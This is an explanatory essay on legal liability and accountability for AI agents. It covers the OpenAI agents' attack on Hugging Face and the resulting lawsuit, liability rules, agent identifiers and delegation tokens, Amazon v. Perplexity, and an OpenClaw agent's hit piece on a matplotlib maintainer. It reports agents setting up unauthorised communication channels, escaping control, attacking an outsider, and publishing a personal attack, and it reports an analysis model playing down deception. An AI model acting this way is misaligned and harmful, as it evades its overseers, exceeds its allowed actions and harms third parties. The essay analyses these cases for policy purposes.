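At the end of July, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Two investigators came from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. They also read about 1,300 transcripts or had software read them. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimated was worth roughly $400,000.

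OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and agreed with them on seven questions about what the agents did and why. Those questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, how well the company investigated it, or whether its planned fixes would help. OpenAI had blocked access to the unreleased model behind most of the attack, even for its own researchers, so the investigators could not query it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from removals noted in the text, it cut nothing important to their conclusions.

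The amount of material also limited the investigation. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that Sol was also responsible for about 5 percent of the activity in the incident. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that in one case it played down a plainly deceptive act. They did not catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

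Some readers thought OpenAI had kept too much control. One critic, commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, praised the investigators but said the report was not truly independent, because their access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The investigators partly concede this, writing that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings and note that OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data.

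The choice of questions was probably a more serious limit than the redactions. A court deciding whether OpenAI was careless would want to know who approved the test, what warnings they had seen and whether anyone was watching, and the agreement excluded most of this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, explains that the company had engaged the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its main findings. But thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report said little about the company's decisions and safety culture. The public therefore knows much less about how OpenAI's managers reasoned than about how the agents did.

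### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It makes two legal claims:

- Unfair competition. California forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models, and that the testing itself endangered people.
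- Public nuisance. This is an interference with rights that a community or a considerable number of people share. The classic examples are blocked roads and foul smoke, but Bonta applies the idea to a continuing risk to anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and sometimes behaved destructively, removed the protections its public models have, and tested them in an environment it had reason to think was insecure. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack and broke its own policies.

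Removing a model's protections can be reasonable in a test, since a model that refuses to attack anything reveals little about what it could do. But the company then has to rely more on the test environment and the people watching it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Several OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up unauthorised ways of communicating since at least May. This is good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen agents cooperating against its wishes, but weaker evidence that it could have foreseen hundreds of them attacking an outsider. Such an attack is easier to foresee, though, when the agents' task is to break into things.

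According to Xinhua, Bonta says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. These totals do not show how serious the incidents were. Some may have ended within minutes and harmed nobody.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and end the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations. He also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted each customer who read a misleading assurance, the total could be far larger. None of the penalties would go to Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim to recover the cost of investigating and repairing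 the damage.

OpenAI replies that it has published two detailed reports, told the affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing such incidents. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Bonta disputes that OpenAI has been open. He says it answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

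Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the accusations. Four nonprofit groups have brought a similar suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they list other incidents, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and ask only for a court order. Their suit partly supports Pusateri's point that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

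### Which duties OpenAI already had

A court shouldn't hold OpenAI to standards first proposed after the attack. But some of OpenAI's duties clearly predated the attack, as the following comparison shows.

| Duty | Before the attack | Proposed or promised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise and set limits | An agreement with California that a committee would review each model's safety and security | Bonta's demand for a court order changing how OpenAI tests |
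| Equip | Ordinary care; OpenAI's assurances that it tested models in secure environments | More isolated environments and tighter limits on internet access |
| Watch and stop | Ordinary care; OpenAI's assurances of robust monitoring | Additional monitoring |
| Keep records | Reports to California of the gravest incidents | Systematic logs of misbehaviour by agents; a framework for disclosing it |
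| Answer for harm | Negligence, nuisance and consumer-protection law | Liability for a model's unintended actions |

The agreement is probably the firmest of the company's own commitments. It is binding, and Bonta signed it in 2025 when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It would help to know whether the committee had reviewed the unreleased model behind most of the attack, and whether it could have stopped the test. If "each model" means only models that OpenAI plans to sell, the agreement may not have covered the riskiest stage of the work.

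No law required OpenAI to say publicly that it watched its experiments closely, but a company that makes such a statement to customers can break consumer-protection law if the statement is misleading. Bonta can use that law to enforce promises that would otherwise not be binding.

The statutes in force were less helpful. Hutchins, a commentator quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, points out that hacking is an offence only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. As passed, it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.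 It is debatable whether the agents' conduct met that test.

OpenAI had no clear general duty to publish every loss of control. The gap between 27 and 80 is therefore strong evidence against the company only if it implied that the 27 were all of them. Shortly after the attack became public, METR proposed a fuller system, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, in which AI companies would log all such incidents and examine the worst in depth. Fifteen states also demand more openness in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. These proposals are sensible, and they are evidence of what OpenAI should do next, but not of what the law required in July.

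OpenAI also does badly on the test of knowledge, power and time. It had the power to end the runs at any time. It also had time to act, since the attack lasted about two and a half days and followed weeks of early signals, whereas the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. OpenAI lacked knowledge, but it could have gained that by watching its own computers. Supervising thousands of agents is hard for any company, but OpenAI chose how many to launch.

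### Should being careful be a defence?

If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it would have to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care. AB 316 already prevents OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defense. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would need to prove only that OpenAI's agents had caused its loss.

The best argument for requiring fault is that these tests are partly a safety measure. A developer has to let a model attack something to learn how dangerous the model is before releasing it. If the developer had to pay for every accident regardless of its precautions, it might run fewer tests, or tamer ones that reveal less. Insurers might also refuse to cover the risk, because an escaped agent can reach almost any computer on the internet. Other companies can learn from a negligence judgment which precaution was missing, but under strict liability a court need only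 establish who caused the harm.

However, a careful company can still expose strangers to considerable risk. The economist Steven Shavell explained the general problem in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to consider them when deciding how much of the activity to do.

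Suppose a test is worth $3,000 to a developer after its costs. With reasonable precautions, it still has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 million of damage to outsiders, an average of $5,000 per test. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes those precautions pays for none of the damage, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $2,000 and would look for a safer method. If better isolation costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of damage to one in 10,000, the expected damage falls to $500 and the developer can expect to gain $1,500 from the test. Under a negligence rule, it would buy the isolation only if it expected a court to learn that the option existed and find it careless for not using it.

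The example leaves out what everyone else gains from knowing that a model is dangerous. If no better isolation were available and that knowledge were worth more than $2,000 a test to them, strict liability would stop a test that should go ahead. This objection to strict liability is serious for safety evaluations, but less so for ordinary training runs, which mostly improve the company's own product.

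Pusateri's remark that every major lab faces the same challenge is useful to OpenAI in a negligence case, because courts look at what others in the industry do. But following industry practice isn't a complete defence. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, even though tugs did not generally carry them. If every lab takes reasonable care and agents still escape, the remark supports strict liability, since negligence law would leave the victims to bear the loss. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

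American courts impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that are highly dangerous even when everyone is careful. But they normally apply it to injuries and physical damage. Copied datasets and a week of emergency repairs probably wouldn't qualify, so legislators would have to extend the rule.

The difficulty of getting evidence strengthens the case for strict liability. Invited investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, and a state attorney general with subpoenas says he received very little. Hugging Face could demand documents in a lawsuit, but it would have to pay for a long dispute about OpenAI's security. OpenAI can find out what went wrong much more cheaply, and strict liability would give it a financial reason to do so.

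On balance, strict liability seems right when a developer runs its own agents and they harm a stranger, because the developer holds every duty, keeps the records and chose to take the risk. The main drawback is that a company that must pay for every incident it discovers may avoid looking for them. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but a smaller victim might not have. Strict liability would therefore need a duty to report incidents, with penalties for concealment larger than the damages the company would avoid.

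### What the proposed rules would have added

The White House has chosen voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, OpenAI and five other companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The government's minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may have little to audit against at first.

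An internal safety team might have added little at OpenAI, which already had a committee to review its models. It would have made a difference if it could have stopped a run and someone had passed on the signals from the weeks before. An outside auditor could have done more by asking before July who would notice if agents left the test environment, and by checking the number of disclosed incidents against the company's own records. The METR and Redwood investigation shows that such an auditor would need access to the decisions as well as the transcripts, and a right to publish that doesn't depend on the company. The accord doesn't compensate anyone, but if OpenAI falsely tells its customers that it is keeping the accord's commitments, a state could sue it much as Bonta has.

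The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, goes further (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which covers the attack on Hugging Face almost exactly. How much that would add depends on whether the final text requires proof of carelessness and whether it covers purely financial losses. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might have seen the early signals if they had looked at experiments in progress as well as finished models. Most of the measures would take eighteen months to start.

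The same liability rule would work less well for PocketOS. The rental firms were third parties and nobody intended the deletion, so they might have claimed against Anthropic, which had never seen the token or the database. Legislators could avoid this by limiting strict liability to agents that a developer runs itself, or by letting a developer recover any compensation it pays from the deployer and the other companies at fault, as British motor insurers can from manufacturers. In either case, the victim must first find out whose agent did the damage.

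## Agent identifiers and the owner who cannot be found

After an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh in February 2026, six days passed before anyone admitted to running it. Shambaugh had no contract with the agent's owner and could see only an account name. He might have known whom to contact if the agent had carried an agent identifier, a label or cryptographic credential that ties an action to the agent that took it and to a responsible party.

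### The attack on a volunteer

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him on why matplotlib's volunteers had become wary of agents. They were receiving so much poor AI-written code that they now required every contribution to involve a human who could show that they understood it.

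According to Willison (2026), the dispute began when an account called crabby-rathbun offered matplotlib a small speed improvement through GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The account seemed to belong to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the post accused him of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because an AI had submitted it.

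That accusation was partly right. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that the maintainers had reserved this easy task for new programmers to learn on. They later decided the improvement wasn't worth having from anyone. But about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to the agent's post.

In a later post on his blog, The Shamblog, he published records showing that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had posted the attack eight hours in. He asked the owner to come forward and suggested that they could prove they controlled the agent, without revealing their name, by sending him a key privately and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

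The operator eventually wrote to him anonymously, and The Shamblog printed much of the statement. The operator called the agent a social experiment in whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran in a sealed-off virtual machine with its own accounts, so it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. It also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

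Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human posed as an agent. The long, regular activity is good evidence that software did the posting, but it can't show what the operator typed. Nobody can check the operator's statement, and the operator had reason to play down their part. Whichever version is true, the operator gave the agent a broad task and the accounts to carry it out, supervised it very little, and never took responsibility for the result under their own name.

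Shambaugh's claim that such attacks come with "zero traceability" is slightly too strong. GitHub and the model companies presumably held email addresses or payment records, which a court could have ordered them to disclose. But a volunteer would have needed a lawyer, perhaps for months, before learning whether the operator lived in a country where the volunteer could sue.

### What an identifier would contain

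In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an identifier for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which an investigator can use to look up that plane's maintenance history as well as facts about its model. The company that runs the AI system for its users would issue the identifier. One part would be the same for every instance of the system, and the other would be unique to the session.

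The identifier would come with information that Chan and colleagues call attributes. They suggest starting with three:

- a system card, which is the developer's description of the system and how it performed in tests;
- a database of incidents involving the system;
- the identifiers of any instances that created this one, or that it created.

The links between instances matter because one agent can start many others. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates several more, perhaps through different AI companies, to make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company records the identifier behind each call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find them anyway by tracing internet addresses, so identifiers might only save time.

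A false identifier could be worse than none, so recipients have to be able to check the identifiers they receive. An attacker might alter an identifier on its way to the recipient, invent one and attribute it to a reputable company, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against invention. The issuer has to bind a genuine identifier to the particular output or request to prevent others from misusing it. These measures don't guarantee that the information in the identifier is correct. Chan and colleagues point out, for example, that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

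The scheme suits an agent that one company runs from start to finish. It works poorly for the matplotlib agent, because the operator ran it privately and used models from several companies, each of which would have issued a different identifier. Chan and colleagues defer the case of agents that people run themselves to later work.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) treats identifiers as one of several shared systems outside the agent. Others would tie an agent to a person or company with a legal identity, give agents separate channels for dealing with websites, collect incident reports, and let services undo an agent's actions. The tie to a legal identity would have mattered most for Shambaugh, since he could not have found the agent's owner from a session identifier alone.

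### How a signed delegation works

An identifier shows which agent acted, but not whether anyone allowed the action. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed record of that permission. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar program read their flight bookings.

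The method depends on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to produce a signature for a particular document, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes a single digit of the document, the check fails. For the furniture maker's invoice agent, the process would run as follows:

1. The purchasing manager logs in with an identity provider, a service that vouches for who she is. The provider issues a user token that represents her.
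2. She registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of what it can and can't do.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both of the others. It lets the agent pay approved invoices to existing account numbers, up to €2,000 each and €15,000 in total, until six o'clock on Friday. It also contains an address where anyone can check whether she has withdrawn it.
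4. The agent sends the tokens to the bank with each payment request.
5. The bank checks the signatures, the expiry time and whether the manager has withdrawn her permission. It then compares the request with the limits, and pays or refuses.

If a fraudster sends an invoice for €4,180, payable to a new account, the bank refuses the payment because both the amount and the account break the limits. This works only if the bank enforces the limits.

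The manager can withdraw the delegation at any time, but the withdrawal takes effect only when the bank next checks with the provider. A bank that saves time by accepting the token without checking might keep paying after she has cancelled. Simultaneous requests can also exceed the spending limit. If the agent has spent €14,000 and two requests for €900 arrive at once, each is within the limit alone, but together they bring the total to €15,800. *Provable Authority* (2026) deals with this by reserving the money for one request before considering the next. It then issues a single-use credential, which also stops a thief from reusing a copied approval.

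Managers don't usually write formal rules, so South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate a manager's ordinary instruction into rules for the manager to review. They admit that the manager may miss a subtle mistake. They also find that it's much easier to limit what an agent can reach, such as a folder or a list of payees, than which tasks it may perform. For example, a bank can check the account number on a payment for timber but can't tell whether the firm needed the timber.

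South and colleagues argue that signed delegations would reduce the need for the rule of apparent authority. This would disadvantage the outsiders whom that rule protects. Once a supplier can check an agent's limits in a second, a court may decide that a supplier who didn't check acted unreasonably.

### Three agents and a fire

Agents can also hire other agents, producing a delegation chain, in which a person instructs an agent and that agent instructs others. Suppose company X, the furniture maker, needs twelve drums of flammable varnish moved to another workshop. Its agent hires the agent of Y, a freight broker, and Y's agent calls the agent of Z, a haulier. Y's agent leaves the word "flammable" out of its request, so Z's agent books an ordinary van. The driver parks it overnight beside a heater. The varnish catches fire, and the fire does €60,000 of damage to the bakery next door.

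To find out what went wrong, the bakery needs a record of each handover:

| What the record must contain | From X's agent to Y's | From Y's agent to Z's |
|---|---|---|
| The agents and the companies responsible for them | X and Y | Y and Z |
| The authority for the handover | A delegation signed by X's purchasing manager | A delegation signed by Y, with a reference to the one from X |
| The instruction as sent | Move twelve drums of flammable varnish | Move twelve drums |
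| How the receiving agent understood it | Hazardous goods, one journey | Ordinary goods, one journey |
| The limits | At most €900; may hire one haulier | At most €750; may not hire anyone else |
| When the authority ends | Friday at 18:00, or when X withdraws it | Friday at 18:00, or when X or Y withdraws it |
| A receipt for what the agent did | The booking with Z | The van, the route and the overnight stop |

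South and colleagues suggest the entry on how the receiving agent understood its instructions. In their example, an accounting agent answers a request by listing exactly which data it thinks it may read, and the user or the first agent approves the list. Here, Y's agent would have seen the words "ordinary goods" and had a chance to notice its omission before the van left. If both sides sign each record and keep a copy, Y can't add the missing word after the fire.

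An agent should never pass on more authority than it received, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, describes cryptographic methods that enforce this limit. They would stop Y's agent from offering Z €1,000, but they can't detect a missing warning, and Y's signature on the faulty instruction would still be valid.

Cancelling one job shouldn't cancel the others. If X calls off the delivery on Thursday, Z's authority for that job should end, but Z may also be carrying goods for another of Y's customers. The survey describes a scheme called VERA that withdraws a single link in the chain and leaves an agent's access in place as long as it still has valid authority from someone else.

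### Dividing the loss

With these records, a court might find Y 60 percent at fault for dropping the warning, Z 30 percent for not asking what was in the drums, and X 10 percent for not checking the booking. Companies can settle some of this allocation in advance through supplier agreements, which the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. But X and Z had no contract with each other, and the bakery had no contract with anyone.

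Under joint liability, as in the PocketOS example, the bakery could collect the full €60,000 from any of the three. This suits the bakery, which may know only who owned the van. But it can be harsh on Z. If Y is bankrupt, Z might pay €60,000, recover €6,000 from X and bear the other €54,000, unless the court makes X take on part of Y's share.

Proportional fault avoids this result by making each company pay only for its own share. The bakery would claim €36,000 from Y, €18,000 from Z and €6,000 from X. If Y is bankrupt, the bakery loses €36,000, even though it did nothing wrong and had no say in which broker X's agent hired.

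A legislator could instead presume that the developer of the first agent is responsible. The company behind X's agent product would then have to pay unless it could show that the fault lay elsewhere. This would give it good reason to make its agents refuse to deal with any agent that doesn't return signed receipts, and one change to the product would cover all its customers. But the developer didn't choose Y or see the varnish. It could easily rebut the presumption here, because the record shows that X's agent passed on the warning, and the bakery would have to start again with Y and Z. When the first agent runs on free software such as OpenClaw, the presumption might also fall on volunteers while the operator stays hidden.

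When a stranger is injured, joint liability seems the best starting point, with a presumption against any company that can't produce records of its own handovers. This version of Cheong and colleagues' presumption would give each company a reason to keep records, including Y, which would otherwise benefit from losing them.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

These schemes assume that agents will identify themselves, but their makers may not want them to. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay out of customers' password-protected accounts, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon wanted Comet to declare the assistant in its user-agent string, a line of text a browser sends to each website to describe itself. Perplexity declined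 to make this declaration, which would have let Amazon block the assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. In March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Perplexity's assistant out of Amazon's store. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorised Perplexity to enter customers' accounts, and that the customers' permission made no difference.

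The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the court read this to mean a person. The assistant is a tool that sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed the site.

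The user's permission was enough here because of how Perplexity had built the product. In an earlier case, the same court held Power Ventures liable for directly causing messages to be sent on Facebook. A developer whose agent contacts Amazon from the developer's own servers might therefore lose where Perplexity won, even if the agent bought the same kettle on the same instruction as Comet's assistant. The distinction fits a law about breaking into computers, but it is a poor basis for deciding who should oversee a purchase.

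Amazon asked the court to reconsider. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that the decision leaves "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for its actions (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). The complaint is fair, although the court had said that it wasn't creating a new set of rules for agents. The court denied Amazon's request on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

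The ruling doesn't give agents a right to hide, because the court said that website owners can still enforce their terms of use as contracts. Ropes & Gray mention hiQ, a company that copied data from LinkedIn. It won an appeal over the hacking law but later accepted a $500,000 judgment for breaking LinkedIn's terms. Under the court's reasoning, however, the shopper may be the one who broke Amazon's terms, and Amazon probably doesn't want to sue its customers.

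Perplexity had a commercial reason not to label its assistant, since Amazon had already said it wouldn't let the product in. The matplotlib agent was fairly open about being an AI and had its code refused partly for that reason. If identifying an agent mainly gets it shut out, developers will avoid it. A rule that requires identification will work better if agents that comply get something in return.

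### How far adoption has gone

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would offer such an exchange. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that he introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It has not become law. Paubox's *Senate bill would create FTC vetted registry for AI agent providers* reports that the draft he released in June covers online platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers. Users could choose an agent provider to deal with these platforms for them. The Federal Trade Commission would develop standards for security and identity, and certify independent bodies to vet the providers.

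According to a summary of the draft bill from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty and face strict limits on their use of users' data. Platforms would have to be open to these agents. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, sees truly independent agents as a possible counterweight to the power of large platforms. The bill seems designed for shopping and social media, so it would help a service like Perplexity's more than a volunteer attacked by an unregistered agent.

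NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to encourage common standards and open protocols for agents, and research on their security and identity. NIST's standards, like its risk framework, are generally voluntary. Warner's draft would also have NIST identify technical standards that let agents work across platforms (DLA Piper, 2026).

Payment companies have more to show. *Provable Authority* describes three schemes:

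- Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the user sign a mandate that is tied to the details of the transaction, so nobody can reuse the signature for a different price or seller. It also returns receipts.
- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop verify an agent.
- The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, standardises how agents go through a checkout.

It makes sense for payments to come first, because banks and card companies already have to decide who bears the loss from a disputed purchase. But the matplotlib agent didn't need to buy anything to attack Shambaugh, so none of these schemes would have identified its operator.

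### Privacy, theft and evasion

If an agent uses the same identifier across the internet, websites could track its user by combining their records of what the agent read and bought, much as advertisers do with cookies. South and colleagues also warn that the identity provider might see every login. They suggest giving each website a different pseudonym, which only the provider can connect to a person. A shop could then report an agent without learning whose it is, and a court could order the provider to reveal the user's name. Chan and colleagues accept that an overreaching government could misuse this power to identify users.

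Shambaugh's conduct supports keeping operators' names private. He found clues to the operator's location but didn't publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt, which a public register of operators would have made easy.

A thief could use a stolen identifier to make an innocent person look guilty. The danger is greater when a credential is as broad as PocketOS's token, since the thief can do almost anything in the owner's name. Low limits and early expiry dates reduce the damage. Chan and colleagues also say that an identifier shouldn't be the only evidence against someone. That is sound advice for a court, but it is harder to follow in an automated service that blocks accounts within seconds.

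The people with the most to hide are the least likely to register. They can run their own agents, borrow someone else's identifier, or make an agent pose as a human. Chan and colleagues reply that services can make anonymity inconvenient. GitHub might let an unidentified agent submit only one change a day, and a bank could bar it from making large payments. This works only if the service can tell that it's dealing with an agent, and tests that separate humans from software are becoming less reliable. Identifiers will therefore probably catch more careless operators than determined criminals. That would still be useful, since the matplotlib operator's own account describes carelessness, not a plan to hurt anyone.

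Small developers might struggle with the cost and paperwork of identifiers, and services that require them could shut those developers out. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues the certificates websites need for secure connections. A similar service could issue identifiers to people who run their own agents. Chan and colleagues also oppose a universal requirement and would start with agents that move large sums or contact people. This seems about right, although contacting people includes leaving comments on a website for programmers, as the matplotlib agent did.

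### A name without a duty

If GitHub had required identifiers and Shambaugh had learned the operator's name within an hour, he could have asked the operator to take the post down and stop the agent. To win damages, he would have had to sue for defamation, which generally covers false statements of fact but not opinions. In the United States, he would also have had to show that the operator was at least careless.

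The operator would answer that they had never read the post. Even if AB 316 stopped them from blaming the agent's autonomy, Shambaugh would still have to persuade a court that a careful operator reads what an agent writes about a named person before it goes online. That may well be a sensible rule, but a court or legislature has to establish it, because an identifier only shows whom the rule would bind.

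Number plates are useful because traffic law already gives drivers duties, and Britain also gives duties to the companies on its self-driving register. Warner's bill combines vetting with a duty of loyalty, though the agent would owe that duty to its user and not to someone like Shambaugh. A law that only required identifiers would have given Shambaugh the operator's name, but it would not have required the operator to read the agent's posts or to stop the agent after the attack.
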